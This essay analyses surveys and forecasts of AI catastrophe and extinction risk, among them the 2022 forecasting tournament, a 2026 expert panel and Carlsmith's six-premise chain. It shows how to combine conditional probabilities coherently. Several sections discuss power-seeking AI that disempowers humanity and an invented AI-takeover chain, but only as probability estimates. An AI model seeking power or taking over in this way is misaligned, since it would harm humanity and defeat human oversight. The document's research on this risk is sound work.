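Two older surveys of AI safety researchers handled overlapping risks differently. Both predate ChatGPT, so their numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 75 researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely it was that various scenarios, such as a war or the misuse of AI, were responsible. They also asked how likely such a catastrophe was. The median estimate was 10% and the mean was 23%. For a catastrophe within 50 years, the median was 5% and the mean was 12%. These lower figures are consistent with the first two, since a catastrophe within 50 years can't be more likely than one at any time.

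Asking about scenarios this way separates disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is from disagreement about what would cause it. A person who expects catastrophe with 5% probability and one who expects it with 50% can still agree that misuse would be responsible in 30% of cases, which commits them to 1.5% and 15% for a catastrophe through misuse. Each person's probability and share have to be multiplied together before averaging across the group. Suppose one respondent gives 40% to catastrophe and a 10% share to war, while another gives 6% and 50%. Their probabilities of a catastrophe through war are 4% and 3%, which average 3.5%, but multiplying the group's mean probability by its mean share gives 6.9%.

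The definition of the catastrophe was very broad and included a future in which humanity survives but falls permanently and drastically short of its potential through poor use of AI. A reader objected that the definition combined using AI too much with using it too little, which would call for opposite remedies. The team defended the combination but agreed that the instructions should have explained it.

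Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, put two questions to the same 44 people. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because of:

1. humanity "not doing enough technical AI safety research"
2. AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended

The median answers were 20% and 30%. The outcomes overlap, but neither contains the other. A case where AI systems act against their deployers' wishes in a way that no amount of research would have prevented fits only the second, while a case where more research might have stopped criminals from misusing a system that follows instructions fits only the first.

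Any pair of answers is therefore coherent, but each pair limits what other probabilities the person can coherently hold. Someone who answers 20% and 30% must put at least 10% on AI systems going wrong in ways that more technical research would not have prevented. Their probability that at least one of the two outcomes happens must be between 30% and 50%. Someone who answers 30% and 20% must put at least 10% on disasters in which AI systems did as their deployers intended, but more research would have helped. Bensinger published both answers for each person, so readers can work out these limits for each respondent, and a follow-up could ask whether respondents accept them.

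The two surveys also conflict with each other. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's outcome included misuse and Bensinger's second question did not, yet their mean was 23% and his was 40%. The mix of respondents explains part of the gap. MIRI staff gave a mean of 80% and made up about a fifth of Bensinger's respondents with a known affiliation, compared with about 2% in the other survey. Without MIRI staff and people of unknown affiliation, Bensinger's mean falls to 28%, but his median is still 26%, compared with 10% in the other survey.

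The answer format may also have contributed. Bensinger asked for a number, while the other team offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. In AI Impacts' polls, people who chose from preset options also gave lower answers.

### Counting each catastrophe once

The simplest way to avoid double counting is to ask experts for the total first. They could give the probability that AI causes more than a million deaths by 2030, by any route, before they see a list of routes. Large financial losses and political harms would need separate totals. Because the experts would give each total directly, the categories could overlap without distorting it. A questionnaire can also flag any total that is smaller than one of its parts or, if the list covers every route, larger than their sum.

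Researchers who want to know how the categories relate can **ask about pairs**. With 24 categories there are 276 pairs, so they would have to choose the few that matter most. Suppose an expert shares the panel's means of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and 16.6% for competitive dynamics. From these alone, the probability of at least one could be anywhere from 21.5% to 59.1%. Now suppose the expert adds three overlaps:

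- dangerous capabilities and weapons: 15%
- dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics: 12%
- weapons and competitive dynamics: 10%

Subtracting the overlaps from the sum leaves 22.1%, but this leaves out catastrophes that belong to all three categories, so their probability must be added back. It can't exceed 10%, the smallest overlap, and it must be at least 5.5%, because the two overlaps with dangerous capabilities add to 27%, which is 5.5 points more than the whole category. The probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore between 27.6% and 32.1%. Asking three extra questions has narrowed the range from nearly 38 points to less than five.

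The third option is to **assign each catastrophe one main cause**, so that the probabilities of the causes add to the total. Official death statistics similarly record one underlying cause for each death and list contributing causes separately. The survey has to state its rule for choosing the main cause, because the category can depend on the rule. The pathogen that killed two million people belongs under weapons if the main cause is the last human act before the deaths, but may belong under competitive dynamics if it is the earliest decision that made the deaths likely.

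A policymaker may care more about which causes could have been removed to prevent the disaster. Ending the race might have prevented it, and so might better safeguards against misuse. Both causes then count in full, so their shares can add up to more than 100%. A survey can collect these answers as well if it reports them as contributing causes and doesn't add them up.

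## Forecasts by severity, date and scenario

The Delphi experts rated 24 overlapping risks for a single deadline. Other surveys use a grid, in which each person forecasts the same danger at several levels of severity and for several dates, and sometimes by cause or under different assumptions about AI progress. A grid with two severities, catastrophe and extinction, and three dates has six answers. Extinction can't be more likely than catastrophe at any date, and neither outcome can become less likely as the deadline moves later. These rules allow three comparisons between severities and four between successive dates, any of which could reveal an inconsistency. Because each person fills in the whole grid, researchers can find inconsistencies within one person's answers, whereas in the AI Impacts surveys they could find them only between groups.

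The probability of a catastrophe with survivors can fall as the deadline moves later. If a catastrophe struck in 2045 and the last survivors died in 2080, there would be survivors in 2050 but not in 2100. The probability of catastrophe minus the probability of extinction can therefore be smaller for a later deadline without any error in the forecasts.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used such a grid in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats to humanity. Hadshar describes how they went through four stages, refining their forecasts and written reasons with teammates. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 for decades, so for dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted the other superforecasters' and experts' answers and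 those who came closest scored best. Participants could also win prizes for good arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

The table gives the median forecasts for AI. The third and sixth rows divide extinction by catastrophe.

| Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
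|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction as a share of catastrophe | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction as a share of catastrophe | 6% | 22% | 25% |

The forecasts closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, so they are a historical record of opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 near-term questions with known outcomes by mid-2025.

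Both groups' medians pass all seven comparisons, but some participants' answers may still have been incoherent. Hadshar describes rewards for accuracy and persuasion but mentions no rule requiring each participant's answers to be coherent. Reciprocal scoring would not enforce coherence, because it rewards good guesses about other people's answers.

### From catastrophe to extinction

Because extinction by 2100 implies a catastrophe by 2100, the shares in the table estimate the conditional probability that an AI catastrophe leads to extinction. For 2100, this probability is about 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the AI experts. The experts thought extinction was 7.9 times as likely as the superforecasters did, which is the product of a factor of 5.6 for catastrophe and 1.4 for the step from catastrophe to extinction. Most of the disagreement was therefore about whether AI would kill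 a tenth of humanity.

Extinction's share of catastrophe risk also rises with the deadline, especially for the superforecasters. Subtracting the 2050 forecasts from the 2100 forecasts gives the risk for the second half of the century. For the superforecasters, this is 1.4 percentage points for catastrophe and 0.35 for extinction, a share of 25%. For the experts, it is 7 and 1.9 points, a share of 27%. The subtraction is not exact, since an extinction in 2055 could follow from a catastrophe in 2048, but it suggests that the superforecasters thought early AI catastrophes were especially survivable.

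These shares are only a rough guide, because the forecaster with the median for extinction may not be the one with the median for catastrophe, so the ratio of the two medians can differ from the typical forecaster's own ratio. Individual answers also vary enormously. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted them to annual risks and found that, excluding zeros, the 95th percentile for AI extinction was 489,000 times the 5th. Seven of the 163 forecasters, including six superforecasters, gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero.

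The share also depends heavily on who is asked. The fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores gave a median of 1.82% for AI catastrophe by 2100, close to the 2.13% for all superforecasters. Their median for extinction was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the full group's 0.38%, so their implied share is about 5%. Hadshar cautions that high scorers might simply know their fellow superforecasters well.

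A grid with more levels of severity would show where the forecast probabilities drop. Reducing eight billion people to 5,000 means killing 99.99994% of them, and many outcomes lie between that and a death toll of 10%. Some forecasters may have answered the extinction question with their probability that 99% of humanity would die, which would leave 80 million people alive. Rows for 50% and 99% would make that mistake harder to make.

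### Causes and totals

The tournament's grid also covered other causes, and the next table gives the superforecasters' medians for 2100. The pathogen figures are sums of separate answers about natural and engineered pathogens. Those answers come from a survey after the tournament, because some funders worried that discussing the subject could spread dangerous information.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
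|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% | 0.7% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Sum of the four | 7.98% | 0.47% | 6% |
| Any cause, as a separate question | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

In these forecasts, nuclear weapons are almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI is about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. A survey with only one level of severity would therefore have given a misleading ranking of the two risks.

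For catastrophe, the sum is slightly below the total. This is coherent if other causes, such as climate change or an unknown technology, contribute at least 1.07 percentage points, or more if the four categories overlap, as they would in a nuclear war that AI starts. The extinction figures are stranger, since the four causes make up less than half of the 1% total. The gap is proportionally larger for 2050, when AI, nuclear weapons and natural causes other than pathogens add up to about 0.04%, compared with a total of 0.3%. Taken literally, these figures imply that most of the extinction risk by 2050 comes from pathogens and from dangers that had no separate question, although the superforecasters put extinction from pathogens at only 0.012% even by 2100.

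The unpacking effect would have the opposite result, making the parts add to more than the whole. The difference may instead come from using medians. If three forecasters each gave 1% to a different cause and zero to the others, the median for every cause would be zero, while the median total would be 1%. Rounding may also have contributed, since 1% is an obvious answer to a question about total extinction risk but much too large for a question about asteroids. An analyst with the individual grids could add up each person's probabilities for the causes and compare the sum with that person's total. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports domain experts' total probabilities by 2100, which were 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction.

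### If advanced AI arrives

A follow-up survey asked tournament participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI with comparably profound effects. The table compares the answers of 78 superforecasters and up to 23 AI experts with their earlier forecasts.

| Median probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
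|---|---|---|
| By 2100, from AI, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arises by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arises by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, the experts' probability of extinction by 2100 is six times the superforecasters', but their probability of extinction by 2200 is only 2.3 times as high. The superforecasters place two-thirds of that risk after 2100, while the experts place one-seventh there. So some of their apparent disagreement about the danger of AI is about how long a disaster would take.

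The law of total probability lets us calculate an implied chance of AGI from the first two rows. If AI could not cause extinction without AGI, the superforecasters' figures would imply a 22.5% chance of AGI by 2070, because 22.5% of 1% is 0.225%. If AI could cause extinction without AGI, the implied chance would be lower. The same calculation gives at most 33% for the experts. But the conditional question did not specify a cause of extinction. Some of the 1% may therefore reflect the risk of nuclear war or disease, in which case the superforecasters could coherently give AGI a higher probability.

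### The expert panel in 2026

More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since June 2025. The panel began with 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

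The panel's ninth survey (Wave 9) ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Respondents estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe under two assumptions about AI by 2030, again using the 10% threshold and five-year window. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the experts' medians.

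| AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Ratio | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The institute summarizes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for the two later dates. The ratio for 2030 is larger but less reliable, because it involves a probability of 0.08% (1 in 1,250), and the "1 in X" experiment showed how much the answer format can change estimates of small probabilities.

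The experts' overall figure for 2100 should lie between 2% and 10%, whatever weight they give to each scenario, provided that moderate progress is no safer than slow progress and no more dangerous than rapid progress. This range is below the 12% from the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, but that doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because the tournament's figure came from 30 AI specialists, while most of this panel are economists, policy specialists or people in industry.

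Wave 9 respondents also estimated the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. The median expert estimate was 15% with rapid AI progress. To avoid the problem with ratios of medians, the institute divided each respondent's AI figure by the same person's total. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. If the 2% for AI in the slow scenario is about 30% of the total, the total is a little under 7%, which leaves nearly 5% for catastrophes in which AI plays no part. In the rapid scenario, subtracting the 10% for AI from 15% also leaves 5%. The experts' answers fit the view that faster AI progress adds AI risk without changing the risk from other causes.

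Respondents disagreed about what the AI share should include. Some who gave a high share wrote that AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Blake, the skeptic in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, had the same difficulty. Someone who takes this view may give AI a share near 100% and still think the world is no more dangerous than someone who answers 30% thinks it is.

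The 62% compared with the Delphi figures in the previous section also comes from Wave 9 and is the median expert's probability of the smaller AI-driven disaster by 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Assuming such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035.

The 50% chance by 2035 is conditional on an event happening, so the overall probability is that figure multiplied by the probability of an event. If respondents assumed an event by 2050, the experts' overall probability is 62% × 25% = 15.5% by 2031 and 62% × 50% = 31% by 2035. If they assumed only that such an event would happen at some point, the multiplier should be higher than 62%, and both results are minimums.

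### Weights for an overall figure

Many readers will want one probability of catastrophe, without any assumption about progress. The panel's first survey had a third scenario, moderate progress, in which AI is an effective collaborator that can write publishable novels and do almost any freelance software job of up to five days. If every future counts towards the scenario it most resembles, the three form a partition, and the law of total probability gives

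P(catastrophe by 2100) = 2% × P(slow) + m × P(moderate) + 10% × P(rapid)

where m is the risk with moderate progress. The institute's summary of Wave 9 gives neither m nor the scenario probabilities. The table shows how much they matter.

| Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall risk if m is 3% | Overall risk if m is 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| 28% | 49% | 23% | 4.3% | 5.8% |
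| 10% | 40% | 50% | 6.4% | 7.6% |

In the middle row, doubling the risk under moderate progress raises the overall risk by about a third. Publishing forecasts for only the two extreme scenarios therefore leaves a large gap, because moderate progress may well be the most likely scenario.

The same people should also provide both the weights and the risks. An analyst should combine each respondent's weights and risks before averaging across respondents, as with the scenario shares in the 2021 survey, because an expert who thinks rapid progress is likely may also think it is especially dangerous.

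### The 23% for rapid progress

The weights in the middle row come from a question that asked the panel, known as LEAP, "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would be closest to the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that it would be closest to the slow one. The question had asked experts to predict the panel's choices, not to give their own probabilities for the scenarios.

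A forecast of the share of panelists who will choose a scenario is not the probability of that scenario. A reader's comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's summary, compares such a forecast to predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, which doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. After this criticism, the institute reworded both the summary and the report. The summary now says the average expert predicts that "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the world most closely matches rapid progress.

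An invented expert shows why the two numbers differ. She gives rapid progress a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 85% of the panel to recognize it, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose "rapid" anyway. The share she should expect is

20% × 85% + 80% × 10% = 17% + 8% = 25%

A second expert is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. He also answers 25%, although his probability of rapid progress is zero.

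Converting the published 23% into a probability of rapid progress requires the same two assumptions about how the panel will vote. With the first expert's 85% and 10%, the probability is 17%. If only 60% of the panel would recognize rapid progress and 5% would choose it wrongly, the probability is 33%. The best answer also depends on the scoring. Under a penalty for squared error, the first expert should answer 25%, the probability-weighted average of the shares she expects. Under a penalty for absolute error, she should answer 10%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

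Some respondents probably missed the difference between vote shares and probabilities, and gave their probability of rapid progress. Each person's three answers had to add to 100%, but this rule could not reveal the mistake because vote shares and probabilities both add to 100%. The data therefore mix answers to two questions in unknown proportions.

The institute asked about votes because no statistic will show in 2030 whether progress was "rapid", while a survey of the panel will produce a result to score the forecasts against. Wave 8, in April and May 2026, improved on this by asking for a probability that the institute can still score. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. This is still a forecast of the panel's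 verdict, so it would match a respondent's own probability of AGI only if they trusted the panel to get it right.

In Wave 8, AGI meant AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of happening, and a 25% chance of happening by 2039 if it happens at all, which implies a 20% chance by 2039. A world that fully matched the rapid scenario in 2030 would almost certainly have such AI, so the chance of a full match by then should be below 20%. However, the scenario only has to be the closest of three, which is a looser test. The 23% is also out of date, because the experts' forecasts of AI's impact on society by 2040 rose somewhat between the first survey and Wave 8.

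### Whether speed causes the risk

The experts' probability of catastrophe by 2100 is eight percentage points higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. These conditional probabilities describe what the experts would believe on learning how fast progress had been. Rapid progress is more likely when regulation is weak and companies are racing each other, and those conditions could be dangerous in themselves, so slowing AI down would not necessarily lower the probability by eight points.

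In an extreme case, they could account for the whole gap. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 12% under weak regulation and 1% under strict regulation, whatever the speed of progress. Suppose also that regulation is weak in 9 out of 11 worlds with rapid progress and in 1 out of 11 with slow progress. Then:

- Rapid: (9 × 12% + 2 × 1%) / 11 = 10%
- Slow: (1 × 12% + 10 × 1%) / 11 = 2%

These are exactly the panel's medians, yet in this example changing the speed of progress without changing the regulation would save nobody.

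The experts probably did think that rapid progress itself causes extra risk. In their written reasons, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. The institute is right to say that the scenarios let it only "partially identify" this extra risk.

Wave 9's forecasts of cybercrime suggest that respondents also used the scenarios as evidence about the present. For 2026, the median expert predicted that losses reported to the FBI would be $25 billion if AI progress up to 2030 was slow, and $31 billion if it was rapid. The year was almost half over, and progress after 2026 can't affect that year's losses. Faster progress in the remaining months could explain some of the $6 billion difference. But respondents may also have reasoned that rapid progress up to 2030 would mean AI was already more capable, or already doing more harm, than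 it seemed.

A catastrophe can also affect which scenario occurs. If one killed a tenth of humanity in 2028, it would probably halt AI research, and the world in 2030 might then match the slow-progress scenario. The forecasts for 2030 could therefore understate the danger of rapid progress. The forecasts for 2100 are harder to interpret because the scenarios stop at 2030. Progress could be slow until then and become rapid in 2035, so the 2% for the slow scenario includes the risk from powerful AI that arrives later.

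To measure the causal effect of speed, a survey would have to describe a change in speed that implies nothing else about the world. It could ask respondents to imagine that an earthquake destroys the factories that make the most advanced AI chips, delaying AI progress by five years while laws, companies and international rivalries stay as they are. The difference between a person's forecasts with and without the earthquake would come closer to the effect of speed alone.

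## Multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities

The 2026 expert panel's forecasts of catastrophe were conditional only on the speed of AI progress. A forecaster can also split a catastrophe into several steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results. By the chain rule, the product is the probability that all the steps happen, provided the estimates are right. People disagree about whether forecasters can make these estimates accurately, and most of the debate has been about Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021).

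### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". The table gives his probability for each premise if all the earlier ones are true, and the running product of these probabilities.

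| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
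| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each running product is also a forecast. The 13.5% after step 4 matches the 14% for trillion-dollar damage in Hadshar's comparison of published estimates. The final 5.1% covers more than extinction, because Carlsmith follows Ord in counting any drastic and lasting loss of humanity's prospects, whether or not anyone dies.

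Small changes to the steps add up quickly. With ten points more on every step, capped at 100%, the product is

75% × 90% × 50% × 75% × 50% × 100% = 12.7%

Lowering the probability of every step by ten points reduces the product to 1.6%. Few people could say whether their probability for step 3 is 40% or 50%, yet shifting every step by ten points is enough to multiply the product by about 2.5 or divide it by about 3. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates for the steps gave products from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, and adding ten points to every step would be enough to produce that increase.

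### Reviewers and superforecasters

Open Philanthropy asked outside experts to review the report and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* collects the public reviews. The table shows six of the twelve, with the product of each reviewer's step probabilities beside the overall probability they stated. The last row gives medians from a later study with superforecasters.

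| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
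| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |

Five of the six gave an overall figure equal or nearly equal to their product. They probably got it by multiplying, in which case it provides no independent check on the steps. Kokotajlo, who was worried about biases in the method, put the overall risk 21 points above his product. This is coherent if he thought catastrophe could also happen without one of the premises being true. Lifland gave separate figures, 30% for Carlsmith's argument and 35% to 40% for any kind of existential catastrophe through AI.

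Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for the superforecasters' study. The participants first worked alone, answering nearly the same survey as the expert reviewers. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where participants could challenge one another as a team, and reopened them in May 2023 for final updates. The table shows the medians of everyone's latest forecasts.

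The superforecasters thought the first three premises were more likely than Carlsmith did. Their medians for those steps multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. For the last three steps, their product is 0.5% and his is 25%, about fifty times as high. So they disagree about what happens after dangerous systems become tempting to deploy, and above all about whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a permanent loss of power. A single overall number from each side would not have shown this. Carlsmith gave less weight to their 40% for step 6 because he sees that step as largely a question of ethics, and he changed his own view only somewhat. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise their product for all six steps to just 0.5%.

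The superforecasters' direct answer to the final question, 1%, was five times the product of their medians. That doesn't prove any of them was incoherent, because the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products. Suppose three people forecast a two-step chain, one giving 90% and 10%, another 10% and 90%, and the last 10% and 10%. Their products are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median product is 9%. But the median for each step is 10%, and those two medians multiply to 1%. The survey also asked each person whether their product differed from the probability they would have given directly, which is a better test because it compares answers from the same person.

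On separate questions, the superforecasters also gave a 40% probability of artificial general intelligence by 2070, but an 80% probability that APS systems would be feasible by then. These estimates can be consistent because the two terms are defined differently, but Carlsmith doubts that the definitions differ enough to justify the gap.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues that estimates of this kind tend to come out far too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In his example, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, so the product was 1.6%. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

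Yudkowsky's main complaint, which Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes, is that people don't really condition on the earlier stages. He thinks Silver was probably picturing the later contests as they looked from 2015, not as they would look after Trump had won the earlier ones. An invented model shows how much this can matter. Suppose there was an even chance that Trump's support was solid. If it was, he had an 80% chance of passing each stage; otherwise, he had a 20% chance. Seen from the start, his chance of passing any given stage is 50%, as in Silver's list. But his chance of passing all six is 13%, about eight times Silver's product, because each success makes solid support more likely. After four successes, his chance of passing the last two is 64%.

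The model shows only that six reasonable answers can multiply to an unreasonable probability if the forecaster answers each as though the earlier stages were still undecided. Trump's win doesn't by itself show that Silver was wrong, since unlikely things happen, and the markets had months of news that Silver lacked.

People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, the market price in late March 2016 implied something like an 80% chance that Trump would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then get through the convention. Someone who has read about overconfidence might hesitate to write 90%. Over a long chain, that caution can make the product much too low. If twenty steps each deserve 99%, their product is 82%, but a forecaster who writes 90% for each gets 12%. A skeptic who wants a low number can therefore get one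 by adding more steps.

Finally, the listed steps may not be the only way to reach the outcome, and then the product leaves out every other route.

### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith had anticipated most of this. He accepts that his product is a lower bound, because AI systems could cause the same catastrophe even if one of his premises were false. Researchers might build APS systems out of curiosity, for example, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. But he argues that direct estimates have biases too. Some outcomes require many things to happen, and a forecaster who never lists them can easily overlook how much has to happen. He made the same point when defending his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* against a reader who raised the fallacy.

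A reader of the *Reviews* noticed that leaving a step out of a chain has the same effect as giving it a probability of 100%. If a probability of 99% for a step seems suspicious, a chain that omits the step should seem at least as suspicious.

As a check, Carlsmith redid the argument with three premises. He gave 65% to APS systems being feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build than tempting but dangerous ones, and 20% to the dangerous ones then causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, and he rounds both this and the original 5.1% to 5%. Strictly, the two versions conflict. The shorter chain doesn't require strong incentives, so it includes every future in which the six original premises hold, and its probability can't be lower than 5.1%. To be consistent with that, his last premise would need a probability of at least 22.6%. Rounding to the nearest 5% could explain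 a gap this small.

The agreement between the two versions is weak evidence that the number of steps did no harm. Carlsmith already knew the answer from the long version, and he admits that he had grown used to thinking in six premises. Giving the two chains to different people would be more informative.

### Many routes to doom, or many to safety

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, agreed in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) that the risk was at least 5%, but thought that figure much too low. He objected that in Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe needs six things to go wrong, so humanity is saved if any one of them doesn't. Soares thinks survival needs many things to go right, and a failure in any of them could be fatal. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes Carlsmith's model as an intersection of conditions and Soares's as a union. Lifland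 similarly objected that the report is framed around how to avoid a catastrophe, when it could be framed around how to reach a state in which catastrophe has become extremely unlikely.

Carlsmith's appendix also has "positive" versions, in which one estimates the probability that each premise is false. These change the wording from doom to safety, but any one false premise is still enough to save humanity, so they don't test Soares's objection.

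The same risk can be written both ways. Take an invented forecaster who thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI systems take over by 2100. As a chain to catastrophe, the steps could be:

1. Someone builds AI systems capable of taking over: 84%
2. Someone deploys such systems with dangerous aims: 84%
3. Those systems try to seize power: 84%
4. People fail to stop them: 84%

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, and their product is 50%. A chain to safety has four steps: no takeover by the leading company's systems, none by other companies' systems, none by governments' systems, and none by anyone else's. If each step also has an 84% chance, given that the earlier ones held, the probability of safety is 50%, which is consistent with the first chain. Soares is right that a takeover could come from any of these four sources, but this doesn't make it likely. If the risk at each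 step were 1%, the probability of safety would be 96%.

Now suppose the forecaster is too cautious and shades every answer a fifth of the way towards 50%, so that each 84% becomes 77.2%.

| | Chain to catastrophe | Chain to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with accurate steps | 50% | 50% |
| Risk with every step shaded towards 50% | 36% | 64% |
| Risk if the forecaster forgets the last step | 59% | 41% |

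The same mistake lowers the estimated risk in one chain and raises it in the other. Yudkowsky's argument about cautious answers applies just as much to a long list of things that must go right, where such answers can greatly exaggerate a small risk. If each of the four steps to safety deserves 98%, the true risk is 8%, but the same shading raises the estimate to 39%. Forgetting a condition for catastrophe also overstates the risk, while forgetting a source of danger understates it.

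Doing both chains exposes the shading, because the forecaster's probabilities of catastrophe and safety would each come out at 36% and add up to 72% instead of 100%.

The structure of the argument also explains less of the dispute between Soares and Carlsmith than their exchange suggests. Soares's numbers form a chain much like Carlsmith's short one. He gave 85% to APS systems being feasible, 95% to their being hard to make safe, and 95% to catastrophe after that, for a product of 77%. Carlsmith's short chain has 65%, 35% and 20%, for a product of about 4.6%. The products differ by a factor of 17 even though the chains have the same structure, so most of the disagreement must be about the probabilities of the steps. Soares expects society to respond incompetently even to clear warnings, while Carlsmith thinks that early disasters might provoke an effective response.

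### How people judge one thing given another

The accuracy of a chain depends on its conditional answers, and psychologists have tested how these relate to people's other probabilities. Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009), in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, showed 45 Princeton students sets of 20 coloured shapes. Each set appeared four times, rearranged each time, and for only one second, which was too short for the students to count the shapes. The students estimated the probability that a random shape was, say, red, that it was a red square, and that it was a square assuming it was red.

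By definition, a conditional probability equals the probability that both things are true divided by the probability of the condition. The students' answers didn't follow this rule. In sets where a third of the shapes of the given kind had the second feature, their direct estimates of the conditional probability averaged 35%, but dividing their other two estimates gave an average of 70%. In sets where the true figure was 89%, the direct estimates averaged 82% and division gave 103%, which is impossible for a probability. People evidently don't judge a conditional probability by estimating the other two and dividing.

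Researchers who build a chain multiply probabilities instead of dividing them. Zhao and colleagues published averages that let us compare this product with the students' direct estimates of both features together.

| True probability of both | Direct answer | Product of the two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 11% |
| 40% | 50% | 37% |
| 80% | 80% | 71% |

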